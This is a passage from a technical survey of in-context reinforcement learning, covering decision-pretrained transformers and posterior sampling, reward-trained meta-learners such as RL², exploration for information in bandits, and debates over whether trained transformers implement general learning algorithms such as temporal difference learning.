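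A network trained to predict the best action explores an action only to the extent that the action might be the best one. It would never pull an arm that gives no reward but provides information about the others. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) states that a decision-pretrained transformer lacks exploration because it learns only from a fixed dataset, and adds a curiosity-inspired training term that uses a reward predictor. That criticism seems too strong if exploration just means trying uncertain actions, but it is fair if exploration means choosing actions for what they would reveal.

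### What the proof assumes

Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence with posterior sampling under several conditions. The trained network must match P(a | s, D) exactly for every record, and posterior sampling must start from the same task distribution as the training data. The records must also be *compliant*, which means that whoever chose the recorded actions used only what was already in the record. If they used other information, confounding would return.

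If the records are compliant, it doesn't matter how they were produced. Random play, Thompson sampling and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm all lead to the same ideal network, provided they can produce the same records.

The plain network explores inefficiently in tasks with many steps because it in effect draws a new task at every step, whereas posterior sampling draws one task at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from each end, with a goal at one end and no evidence about which. Posterior sampling picks an end and gets there in ten steps. The plain network steps left or right with probability ½ each time, so it takes 100 steps on average to reach an end.

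Lee and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a modified network, which also receives the states and actions of the current episode so far, written ξ. During training, the actions in ξ are optimal actions for the hidden task, so they count as evidence:

P(τ | D, ξ) ∝ P(τ | D) × ∏ π*_τ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Once the agent in the corridor has stepped left, the modified network infers that the goal is on the left and keeps going. This looks like the self-delusion from the game with the prize and the frog, although the comparison is an inference that Lee and colleagues do not make. The network treats its own randomly chosen step as an expert's move, which is useful here because it keeps the agent on course for one episode. Afterwards the interactions go into D, where actions don't count as evidence, so the delusion ends. The experiments used the plain network, which Lee and colleagues call a convenient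 approximation for tasks with many steps.

### Results in bandits

In their first experiments, Lee and colleagues used five arms. They drew each arm's average payout at random between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each pull. They trained a small four-layer transformer on records of up to 500 pulls.

Offline, it did as well as Thompson sampling and much better than picking the arm with the highest average so far, which can favor an arm because of a few lucky payouts. Suppose one arm paid 1.0 on its only pull and another has averaged 0.9 over 50 pulls. This rule picks the first arm, but given the noise and the range of possible payouts, the chance that the first arm is better is only about a quarter.

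The online tests measured *regret*, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. The transformer matched both Thompson sampling and UCB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried arms, though nobody had trained it to explore. It still performed well when the test noise was stronger or weaker than in training, and when the payouts were 0 or 1.

The linear bandit result is more surprising. Each of the ten arms had two fixed features, and its average payout was a weighted sum of them, with weights that differed from task to task, so pulling one arm also gave information about the others. The records came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. The transformer explored much more efficiently than that algorithm, and nearly as well as LinUCB, a version of UCB that knows the features. Algorithm distillation on the same records, if it worked perfectly,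 would have reproduced the algorithm's inefficient exploration. The decision-pretrained transformer could do better because its labels came from the tasks rather than from that algorithm, and the relationship between the arms affects which arm is likely to be best given a record.

Lee and colleagues also trained a version on records that contained the best arm more often than chance. These records are not compliant, because whoever chose the arms had some information about which was best. That network behaved like a pessimistic rule that avoids rarely tried arms, which makes sense when arms that were tried more often are more likely to be good.

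### Results in tasks of many steps

Lee and colleagues tested the transformer in the 10-by-10 dark room with 20 held-out goals, 100-step episodes and a start in the corner. Given records of random play that had earned an average return of 1.1, it earned 61.5. The best possible return, averaged over all 100 cells, would be 92. Whenever the record contained a visit to the goal, the agent walked straight there. Algorithm distillation did well with expert records but worse with random ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to its training, which teaches it to improve on the policy in the context but not necessarily to jump to the best one.

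Starting with an empty context, the transformer found the new goals faster on average than algorithm distillation and ended with higher returns than RL², the network trained directly on reward. PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, made no significant progress in the same 40 episodes.

Three further tests changed what the agent had to infer:

- With the goal fixed in a corner and the effects of the actions scrambled, 100 random steps were enough for optimal play under all 20 new scramblings.
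- With demonstrations of routes to two other goals, the network combined parts of them into a route to a third.
- In a 3D room with four coloured boxes, it found the right box from camera images more efficiently than the two rival methods. There are only four such tasks and all of them occurred in training, so this one shows that the method can cope with images but not that it can handle new tasks.

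A practical problem with this method is that it requires the optimal action for every training task. Lee and colleagues instead trained PPO agents on the 80 training goals, then used the agents' learning records as contexts and their learned policies to produce the labels. The resulting network did about as well as the one trained on optimal labels. It also beat algorithm distillation trained on the same data, so its advantage doesn't come only from better data.

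### How much the guarantees cover

If the equivalence holds, the known guarantees for posterior sampling carry over. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Lee and colleagues derive an expected regret over K episodes of at most the order of

C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK),

ignoring logarithms. C is the most by which any task can be more common at test than in training. Because the bound grows with √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. A task that never occurred in training makes C infinite, so the bound doesn't explain the success with new goals.

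Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, dropped the assumption of a perfect fit. In their framework, supervised training teaches a network to imitate the expert's average action given only what the record shows. For algorithm distillation, that average is the source algorithm itself, and for decision pretraining it is Thompson sampling. They bound the difference in total reward between the trained network and this target by

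c T² √R × (√(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε).

T is the number of rounds, n the number of training records, N a measure of how many different behaviours the network can represent, and ε the error of the best network available. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and c is a constant. R measures how much the training records differ from those the target algorithm would produce.

R is 1 for algorithm distillation, but for decision pretraining it can grow exponentially with T. Suppose the training records come from random pulls of five arms, while the target algorithm has settled on one arm. Each round then multiplies R by 5, so R reaches almost ten million after ten rounds. Lin and colleagues suggest mixing in records from the target algorithm or a similar one. If half the records come from the target itself, R can't exceed 2. But then you already need Thompson sampling to train a network to do it.

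They also prove that, at least for linear bandits, some transformer can approximate Thompson sampling with a number of layers that grows roughly with √T. That gives a regret of order d√T for d features, up to logarithms, plus the imitation error above. But the bound is not very informative at realistic sizes. Their own experiment had T = 200 and n = 100,000. With c, R and N set to 1, ε to 0 and δ to 0.05, the bound is about 360, although total payouts over 200 rounds of 0 or 1 can't differ by more than 200. The bound is best read as describing what happens with far more data.

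The experiment is better evidence. In a five-armed bandit with payouts of 0 or 1, the trained network's regret followed that of Thompson sampling, which was higher than UCB's. A network that had merely found some good strategy would not be expected to share this weakness. However, Lin and colleagues mention early experiments in which their networks did not generalize well to shifted rewards or longer runs, a less encouraging result than Lee and colleagues found.

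*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) had already found that a trained transformer was greedier than posterior sampling but explored more than a rule that averages the optimal actions of all the tasks still possible. In some cases the transformer's early regret was lower than that of either rule with the exact posterior. Posterior sampling can waste pulls, as in the two-arm example, so a departure from it isn't necessarily a defect.

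### Testing the Bayesian account

The most direct test so far comes from Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They use a broad definition, under which a network is a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks and some fixed rule for acting in each task together reproduce its action probabilities. They then derive two conditions that any such sampler must meet.

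The first is *sufficient-statistic invariance*. In a bandit with normally distributed noise of known size, the number of pulls and total reward for each arm contain all the information in the record about the arms. Two records with the same pull counts and totals must therefore lead to the same action probabilities. In the two-arm example, a failure on arm 1 and a success on arm 2 give 1/17 in either order. Likewise, two pulls of an arm with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 must count the same as two with rewards of 0.4 and 0.6.

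The second is the *martingale property*, which means that a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. After the first failure in the two-arm example, the probability that arm 1 is best is 0.2. If the agent now pulls arm 2, the pull succeeds with probability 0.68, lowering the 0.2 to 1/17, and fails with probability 0.32, raising it to ½. The weighted average is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, the same as before the pull.

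To test invariance, Chen and colleagues altered records in two ways that preserve each arm's number of pulls and total reward. They either sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise that sums to zero. They then compared the network's probabilities before and after each change on 5,000 records from separately drawn tasks, and tested whether the average difference was zero. For the original decision-pretrained transformer, they ran 56 such tests across three kinds of bandit, several record lengths, and both offline and online use. Only sorting was possible when payouts were 0 or 1. All 56 tests rejected invariance, with p-values ranging from 0.0002 to below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

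The original network doesn't predict rewards, so it can't generate the imagined futures that the martingale test needs. Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict rewards as well as actions. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next pull and its reward in records of Thompson sampling. Both failed all the invariance tests. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two of them.

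The result for DPT′ may be partly an artefact of its training. If it learns to predict the best arm together with that arm's reward, then whenever it simulates pulling an arm, it generates the rewards of a good arm. In the earlier example, arm B has a 40 percent chance of being the best, and even a perfectly trained DPT′ would on average raise this to 55 percent after one simulated pull. This objection is inferred from how Chen and colleagues describe the training. It doesn't apply to GDPT, whose training records contain whatever rewards actually followed.

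Sensitivity to the order of the records does not explain all of these failures. Chen and colleagues had given their networks information about the position of each pull, which Lee and colleagues had deliberately left out. So Chen and colleagues also built versions of the original network and DPT′ that cannot respond to order, and tested them on bandits with normally distributed noise. These versions pass the sorting test by construction, but they still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

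### What the tests refute

They show that these trained networks are not exact posterior samplers, if the assumption about noise holds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers networks that fit perfectly. Together, the two results imply that the networks didn't fit the ideal probabilities exactly, because the training data met the theorem's requirements for data and bandits avoid the problem of multi-step episodes. That isn't very surprising for a four-layer transformer trained on a finite amount of data.

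It is harder to tell how far off they are, because a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. With 5,000 pairs, an average shift of half a percentage point in one action's probability, with a spread of five points between records, gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The smallest p-values require an average shift of about half the spread. Such a shift is certainly systematic, but it could still be small, because the spread itself could be small.

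The altered records are also unusual. Rewards in a real run of 500 pulls almost never rise from start to finish, and the replacement noise was nearly twice as large as the noise in training. A network could be close to the posterior on ordinary records and still go wrong on these. The replacement test also relies on the network treating the size of the noise as known. A Bayesian who was unsure of the size would be right to respond to more scattered rewards. The size never varied in training, so the ideal network would have learned it, but a network that hadn't could fail this test and still be Bayesian in some other sense.

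The evidence from ordinary records is mixed. Lee and colleagues had found that the original network matched Thompson sampling's regret, but Chen and colleagues report a gap in both regret and action probabilities in bandits with normally distributed noise. GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in these bandits, but its action probabilities still differed offline. Good performance therefore can't show that a network is a posterior sampler, just as low regression error couldn't show that a transformer was running gradient descent.

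To explain exploration, it is enough that the loss pushes the network to spread its probability over actions that could still be the best, and that the agent then samples from those probabilities. This is a much weaker condition than exact equivalence. A network can spread its probability too widely or too narrowly, or be somewhat sensitive to irrelevant details of the record, and still find the good arm. However, Chen and colleagues tested only bandits, and nobody has yet extended their tests to the dark room or other tasks with many steps. For those tasks, the theorem also doesn't cover the plain network that Lee and colleagues ran.

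## What changes when the network is trained on reward itself?

Decision-pretrained transformers and distilled networks both learn by copying actions from another source. In the oldest form of in-context reinforcement learning, the network instead chooses its own actions during training, and its weights shift towards behaviour that earned more reward over several episodes of the same task. The result is a *reward-trained meta-learner*, "meta" because the training shapes how the network learns.

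### Adding up reward across episodes

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published this method in the same month. Both groups trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives its previous action and the resulting reward. The hidden state has the same role as the context in a transformer.

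In RL², the experimenters draw a task, clear the hidden state and let the network play n episodes. The environment resets after each episode, but the hidden state does not. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ ],

where rᵢₜ is the reward at step t of episode i, and the average is over tasks and the network's own actions. Duan and colleagues also discount later rewards.

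Training on the sum of returns over episodes credits a search in one episode with the reward it leads to in later ones. Suppose the network finds the goal in the dark room on the last move of the first episode, for a return of 1, and walks straight there in the second, for a return of 16. The search is credited with the total of 17, whereas it would be credited with only 1 if training counted each episode separately.

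The 2026 review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* concludes that maximizing reward over several episodes creates an implicit need to explore as fast as possible. That seems slightly too strong, because training on total reward favours only as much exploration as will increase that total in the time available, and sometimes that is very little.

For example, on bandit problems with 50 arms and only 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues report an average total reward of 84.9 for RL² and 64.5 for Thompson sampling. Even a greedy rule that always pulled the arm with the highest estimated reward got 78.0. Thompson sampling kept trying arms that might have been the best, although too few pulls remained to benefit from finding out.

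With 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9, still ahead of Thompson sampling but well behind the 463.7 of the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for independent arms when later rewards are discounted. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched that method's score. So the network could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. The successful imitation also fits the earlier argument about complete records, since the Gittins method bases each pull only on earlier pulls and payouts.

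The same weakness appeared in a task where the agent had to find a target in a maze from camera images. In the best training run, successful routes in small mazes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. But the agent sometimes found the target in the first episode and then searched for it again in the second. Results also varied greatly between training runs that started from different random weights.

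### Paying for information

Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0. An eleventh arm also gives 0, but pulling it reveals which arm gives 1. The agent has 20 pulls.

Posterior sampling never picks the eleventh arm, because that arm is never the best. It tries the other arms in random order and drops each one that fails. It is equally likely to fail any number of times from 0 to 9 before it finds the good arm, so on average it forfeits 4.5 pulls and earns 15.5. An agent that starts with the eleventh arm forfeits one pull and earns 19.

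Three training targets lead to different behaviour here, assuming that each network learns its target perfectly:

| Training target | Pulls forfeited, on average |
|---|---|
| The best arm, given a record (decision pretraining) | 4.5 |
| The next pull of UCB (algorithm distillation) | 10 or more |
| The next pull of a learner that starts with the eleventh arm (algorithm distillation) | 1 |
| Total reward | 1 |

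UCB does badly because it tries every arm once before it compares them. The two rows for algorithm distillation differ only in their source, so distillation can transfer the use of the eleventh arm, but no more readily than any other behaviour of the source.

Decision pretraining discourages the network from pulling the eleventh arm, because that arm is never the correct label. The network will therefore not pull that arm to find out which one is good. But if the network were given a record that already contained such a pull, it would choose the good arm at once, provided its training records had included such pulls.

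This suggests a distinction between two kinds of exploration. *Incidental* exploration means learning something from an action that might have been the best one anyway. *Deliberate* exploration means taking an action known to be worse now, only for what it reveals. Of the three targets, only total reward selects for deliberate exploration as such, because only it favors accepting less reward now as a means to more later. At deployment, however, all the networks run in the same loop.

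Wang and colleagues ran a very similar experiment. Nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and an eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm paid 5. Each task lasted five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm paid 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Thompson sampling, even with correct prior knowledge, searched through the other arms, which works out to 11 on average.

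Training on reward may not find this strategy easily. Until the network has learned to interpret the eleventh arm's payout, pulling that arm reduces reward by 0.85 on average, so the early updates should discourage it. Wang and colleagues made the problem easier by giving each possible payout its own input. They also added a bonus for unpredictable actions and gradually reduced it to zero during training.

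### The general problem

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use nearly the same example to illustrate a general limitation of Thompson sampling and UCB-type methods. These methods choose only actions that have some chance of being optimal, so they miss *indirect information*, which is what an action reveals about other actions. (Their version of UCB accounts for how the rewards are related, so it never pulls the revealing arm.) The loss grows with the number of arms. With 1,000 ordinary arms, posterior sampling would lose 499.5 pulls on average, while using the revealing arm would still lose only one.

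The policy with the highest expected total reward would handle this correctly, but computing it is generally infeasible. Russo and Van Roy instead propose choosing actions so as to minimize

(expected regret on this pull)² / (information gained about which action is best).

In the ten-arm example, an ordinary arm has an expected regret of 0.9 and provides 0.47 bits of information, for a ratio of 1.73. The revealing arm has a regret of 1 and provides 3.32 bits, for a ratio of 0.30, so the method picks it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that this approach often outperforms Thompson sampling.

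This ratio counts only information about the best action. Russo and Van Roy show that a method that counts all information about the environment can keep giving up reward to learn facts that don't affect its decisions. In their example, a shop always does best by offering its whole range and letting the customer pick a favourite, but the method keeps withholding favourites to learn how the customer ranks the rest.

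Information-directed sampling also shows that an agent can explore deliberately without looking many steps ahead. It evaluates only the next pull and doesn't account for how many remain. On the last pull, it would still choose the revealing arm if the good arm were still unknown. A policy that maximizes total reward would instead choose an ordinary arm, because that arm has an expected payout of 0.1 and the information has no further use.

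### How far ahead reward counts

Training on reward favours deliberate exploration only if the return being maximized includes the later benefit of exploring. If each pull were a separate episode and training maximized each episode's return by itself, the eleventh arm would never be worth pulling.

Discounting has a similar effect. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) report in *AMAGO* that unstable training had restricted nearly all comparable methods to discount factors of at most 0.99. At 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. Their method trains a transformer on long records with several discount factors at once. It normally chooses actions using a factor of at least 0.999, at which the same reward counts for at least 61 percent of an immediate one.

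Researchers compared an agent trained on reward itself with algorithm distillation in a version of Dark Key-to-Door, a grid with an invisible key and door. They could set the period over which the agent maximized reward, so they could train it to adapt within 500 steps. The distilled network needed several thousand more steps because its training histories limited how fast it could improve.

It also matters whether early rewards count. *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between maximizing the total return over k attempts and maximizing only the return of the last one. Suppose only the last of ten pulls counts in the ten-arm example. The first nine are then enough to identify the good arm by trying the ordinary arms one at a time. Training would not favour the eleventh arm in this case, although it would if there were fewer pulls before the last one.

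### Larger task families

The bandits and mazes of 2016 were small problems. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the RL² approach to a pool of 25 billion tasks in a simulated 3D world. Each task combines a world, a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into something else when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets one to six attempts at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds.

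Most randomly drawn tasks were too easy or too hard to learn much from, so the team used an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability. For the first 4 billion of 100 billion steps, as well as training on reward, the agent learned to imitate a smaller teacher network that had also been trained on reward.

On more than 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks, the agent did better when it had more attempts. It kept improving for up to 13 attempts, twice as many as in training. In a typical hand-designed task, it first tried combining different objects, sometimes reaching a dead end. Once it found a solution, it repeated it more efficiently in later attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose with practice at least as steeply as that of human players. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag.

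Networks trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than networks of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. Performance also depended on the network's memory. A plain recurrent network of the kind used in 2016 failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention to it recovered most of the performance of a transformer.

The tasks in that pool all come from one simulated world. *AMAGO-2* mixes entirely different games and robot tasks, without telling the network which one it is playing. Different games have different reward scales. If the network's estimate is off by 10 percent in a game with returns of 10 and another with returns of 1,000, the squared errors are 1 and 10,000, so training mostly improves the second game. Grigsby and colleagues therefore have the network predict which bin a return falls into instead of the number itself,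 so that errors of the same relative size count about equally. They report significant progress on five sets of tasks, but consider the 45 training tasks in one robotics benchmark too few for a network to learn to adapt to entirely new tasks.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the same training target to a language model. It trains the model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack to maximize total reward over several episodes, and tests it on different games, including Mastermind.

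### Combining old records with reward

*AMAGO-2* also makes the boundary between imitation and reward training less clear. Its loss for actions is

−log π(a | h)

for each recorded action a that the network estimates to be better than its own average choice given the record h, and zero for the rest. This is the loss from algorithm distillation with a filter. The network still fits its outputs to recorded actions, but estimated future reward determines which ones.

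*Vintix II* (2026), which scales up decision pretraining, classes both that method and algorithm distillation as imitation learning. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept the transformer and the learning histories of algorithm distillation but replaced the imitation loss. Their network estimates Q(h, a), the total future reward from taking action a after record h and then acting as well as possible. In the simplest version, it learns to match

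r + γ max Q(h′, a′),

where r is the next reward, γ the discount factor and h′ the record after the action. When acting, it picks the action with the highest Q.

The ten-arm example shows what this could add, although Tarasov and colleagues did not test such a case. With ten pulls left and no discounting, pulling the eleventh arm has a value of 0 + 9 = 9. Pulling an ordinary arm has a value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, since after a failure the best plan is to pull the eleventh arm next. Suppose the source learners pulled at random. A distilled network would copy the random pulls, but the value-based network could learn from the same records that whichever arm the eleventh arm reveals gives a reward of 1. The formula would then carry this value back to the pull of the eleventh arm, so the network could find a strategy that no source learner had followed. In tasks with resets, this works only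 if the value estimate extends beyond the end of the episode.

The value-based methods did better on average than algorithm distillation across more than 150 datasets from grid worlds and simulated robots. In the grid worlds, the best of these methods improved results on new tasks by 28.8 percent and the simplest by 16.6 percent. On a harder benchmark, performance doubled. Algorithm distillation was slightly ahead in the small dark room with only 20 or 40 training goals and one history for each.

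In a dark room, any unvisited cell might be the goal, so incidental exploration is enough and these gains aren't evidence of deliberate exploration. The best method in the grid worlds also used conservative value estimates, which penalize high values for actions that the records don't support. That helps when a network would otherwise overestimate untested actions, but it could also discourage an action that reveals useful information if the source learners had rarely taken it.

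### A strategy learned as a habit

A network can give up reward for information without working out that the information will be useful. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the informative arm was the eleventh in every task, and its payout always identified the best arm using the same code. A network that had learned only to pull arm 11 first, and then the arm whose number is ten times the payout, would earn as much as one that compared the consequences of each pull.

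In that case the comparison took place during training. Runs that began with arm 11 and then used what its payout revealed earned more reward, so the updates made them more likely. The trained network would act on the result of that comparison without repeating it. Its behaviour would still be deliberate exploration as defined above, because the definition depends on the reward the action gives up and the information it reveals, not on how the network arrives at the action.

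More varied tasks make a single fixed opening less useful, but a network could still learn many habits and choose between them. Moeini and colleagues describe a hypothesis of this kind about the early reward-trained networks, which did well only on tasks similar to those in training. Such a network might use its record to identify a similar training task and then act as if it were in it. They think newer systems, including DeepMind's agent, generalize better, but they consider the reason for this an open problem.

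One of that agent's failures fits the hypothesis. The Adaptive Agents Team found a task that people could solve and the agent couldn't, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in the agent's world, so it had little chance to learn a habit for them. But a network that worked out the consequences of its actions could also fail there, if it had never learned what happens when one object pushes another.

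## What procedure does the trained network carry out?

A rising return shows that a network makes good use of its record, but very different procedures could produce the same rise. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2022, soon after the first algorithm distillation results. He thought the transformer needed only one rule in the dark room, while many readers had concluded that it had learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm.

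### One rule for the dark room

The goal in the dark room stays in place from one episode to the next, so a single episode that ends on the goal reveals the whole task. Marks suspected that the network had learned, roughly, to go to where an earlier episode ended if that episode ended with a reward, and otherwise to wander. He allowed that it might also play badly when its record looks like a beginner's, since such records usually continue with bad play, or try another part of the room after an episode without reward.

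A network that follows this rule doesn't estimate values or plan a search, and the rule is useful only for returning to a fixed place. Marks thought the experiments could hardly have shown more than that. The 81 goal cells count as 81 tasks only if "task" is defined very narrowly, and each one is easy.

Marks's account also covers the failure of the network trained on experts. Every expert episode ends with a reward, so training on these episodes doesn't teach a network to respond differently when the reward is missing. He guessed that such a network picks some goal cell and keeps going back to it, whether or not it gets a reward there.

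A smooth learning curve isn't evidence against the rule. Suppose a wandering agent has a 20 percent chance of finding the goal in each episode. After 1, 2, 5 and 10 episodes, 20, 36, 67 and 89 percent of runs will have found it. The average return over many runs climbs gradually, even though each run jumps from failure to success. Good scores on new goal cells aren't evidence against the rule either, because it refers to wherever the reward was, which can be any cell. In Key-to-Door, the rule would need a second part for the door. In the bandit experiments, the network coped when the rewards moved from odd to even arms, so it can't have been relying on a memorized list of good arms. It could still be following another short rule, such as preferring arms that have given rewards.

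Some replies to Marks accepted the rule but disputed its importance. One commenter pointed out that later work would use broader tasks, and that some real distillation might also be happening. Another would not have been surprised by a distilled learning algorithm, since a model that can imitate agents should also be able to imitate a crude learner. A third asked about Watermaze, where the agent must navigate from camera images. Marks estimated that the context there held only one or two episodes of 50 steps, which would leave little to learn from beyond a recent good run.

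Context length was also his main doubt about the whole approach. In a large environment with random outcomes, an agent needs many observations to estimate what leads to what, and it can't do this if old observations keep dropping out of the context. Ma and colleagues' compressed summaries ease this problem but don't make the tasks more varied.

### The transfer test

Marks said he would change his mind if a network trained only on dark-room tasks could learn, in context, a task that involves collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He would take this as strong evidence of a fairly general learning algorithm.

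Later results mostly show generalization within a family of tasks. Networks distilled from only 10 dark-room goals did not learn to find new goals, so even Marks's simple rule seems to require many examples. DeepMind's agent adapted to far more varied tasks, but all came from one simulated world.

Xie, Chandra and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026). Performance often improves with more context even on tasks quite unlike those in training. They think this suggests a reinforcement learning process inside the network, because memorization is hard to square with it. Their argument leaves out a possibility between these two, which is that the network could be using a short rule that works on tasks that never occurred in training but isn't a general learning algorithm.

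Failure to transfer isn't decisive either, because a network that fails Marks's test might still be running a specialized procedure. A controller for a robot hand can learn to adapt within seconds to hands of different shapes, far faster than the general algorithm that trained it, and still be useless in a video game. It adapts quickly because it doesn't have to relearn what the training tasks have in common. Passing the test would still be good evidence of a general procedure.

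### From forecasting to learning

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has described how ordinary prediction can shade into learning, using a series of imaginary climates:

- Rain always lasts exactly two days. A model trained on this climate will forecast a second rainy day after the first.
- Rain tends to persist. One rainy day now raises the forecast for the next, which looks a little like learning from a single example.
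- The longer it has rained, the likelier it is to continue. The model gets better at forecasting rain the more rainy days it sees, with no change to its weights.
- The pattern itself drifts. For a while rain and sun alternate, then long wet spells become likely to end, then some cycle repeats. To forecast well, the model has to work out from recent days which pattern currently holds.

At each stage, the model has learned only the probability of tomorrow's weather given the weather so far. By the last stage it resembles a general learning algorithm, but a separate learner doesn't have to appear inside it at any point.

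A formula shows how little the forecasts reveal. Suppose each place has its own fixed chance of rain, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After k rainy days out of n, the best forecast is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

If it rains every day, the forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The same numbers come from a rule that corrects a running estimate after each day:

new p = old p + (x − old p) / (n + 3),

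where x is 1 for rain and 0 for sun, and n is the number of days before the new one. The first formula looks like a conditional probability and the second like a learning algorithm, but no forecast could tell them apart.

A network that used a table with a separate entry for every possible 20-day record would have to store about a million entries, while one that used the running estimate would store only p and n. Demski suggests that beyond some level of variety, learning a general way of adapting may be easier for a network than learning every case separately.

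Demski also distinguishes learning a task from locating it, which means recognizing which familiar task the network has been given. A language model that answers sums correctly after a few examples may only have recognized that the text contains arithmetic. Demski leans towards treating a general learning procedure and a very good conditional model as meaningfully different, but he leaves open which of the two the reinforcement learning examples contained. One commenter thought the difference was more a matter of degree, like that between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice. If so, it makes more sense to ask how wide a range of tasks a network's procedure covers, and what it computes along the way, than whether the network "really" learns.

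### What a transformer can compute

One line of research starts from a known algorithm and looks for weights that make a transformer carry it out. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for temporal difference learning, which estimates how much discounted reward will follow each state under a fixed policy. They describe each state by a list of numbers φ and estimate its value as w · φ, where w is a list of adjustable weights. In their construction, each layer of the transformer performs one update over the n steps in the record:

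w ← w + (α/n) Σ (r + γ w · φ′ − w · φ) φ.

Here r is the reward at a recorded step, φ and φ′ describe the states before and after it, γ is the discount factor, and α is the step size. The bracketed term is the *temporal difference error*, the amount by which the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the current estimate.

Suppose a record has two steps, from A to B with no reward and from B to the exit with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let each update correct the whole error. All estimates start at 0.

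1. The first layer raises the value of B to 1. The value of A stays at 0, because B had no value yet.
2. The error at A is now 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the second layer raises the value of A to 0.9.

Each layer carries the reward one step further back, so a network with a single layer would still value A at 0. For each recorded step, the transformer keeps a number that starts as the reward and then becomes that step's current error. It values a new state by adding up the errors of the steps that began in similar states, without ever writing out w.

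This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore also trained a three-layer network on 4,000 random versions of a small standard test environment. They trained it only to estimate values well and left all its weights free to change. Averaged over 30 training runs, the learned weights still came close to the constructed ones, apart from scale. The same network could have run residual gradient, a different method for estimating values, but it didn't learn to. Temporal difference learning also didn't emerge when the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same in every task. This fits Demski's suggestion that variety favours a general procedure, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

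These networks estimate values but don't choose actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extended the approach to two algorithms that improve a policy. One of them, SARSA, uses almost the same update but estimates the value of each action in each state, so an agent can favour the action with the highest value. The paper's one-layer transformer receives the current weights w and 20 steps of experience, and returns the updated w. An ordinary program uses the new w to choose the actions for the next 20 steps, and the loop repeats.

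The network was trained to reproduce SARSA's updates on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. On 100 new tasks, it closely followed SARSA and approached the best possible return. The remaining gap came from SARSA's simple value formula, which could not represent the best policy exactly. On a task unlike the random training tasks, where the agent has to walk around a cliff, the network matched SARSA's results to two decimals and found the shortest safe path.

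This is the kind of transfer that Marks asked for, but in a system that had most of the algorithm built in. The experimenters supplied w as a separate input and trained the network directly on the correct update, and the surrounding program turned values into actions. A network that receives only past observations, actions and rewards has to learn all of this. Even with this help, the network for the second algorithm, actor-critic, no longer learned the exact update when it received raw descriptions of the actions instead of a precomputed term. The proof that training succeeds applies only if the weights start close enough to a solution.

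Both constructions use linear attention. With the softmax attention of ordinary transformers, Liang and Lai's single-head network did worse than the algorithm it was copying.

Xie and colleagues replaced layers with *chain of thought*, in which a model generates intermediate results and reads them back before it answers. In their case the intermediate results are versions of w, not words. One layer performs one temporal difference update and appends the new w to its input, so k generated steps give k updates. They prove a bound of the form

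error after k steps ≤ C × (ρᵏ × initial error + floor),

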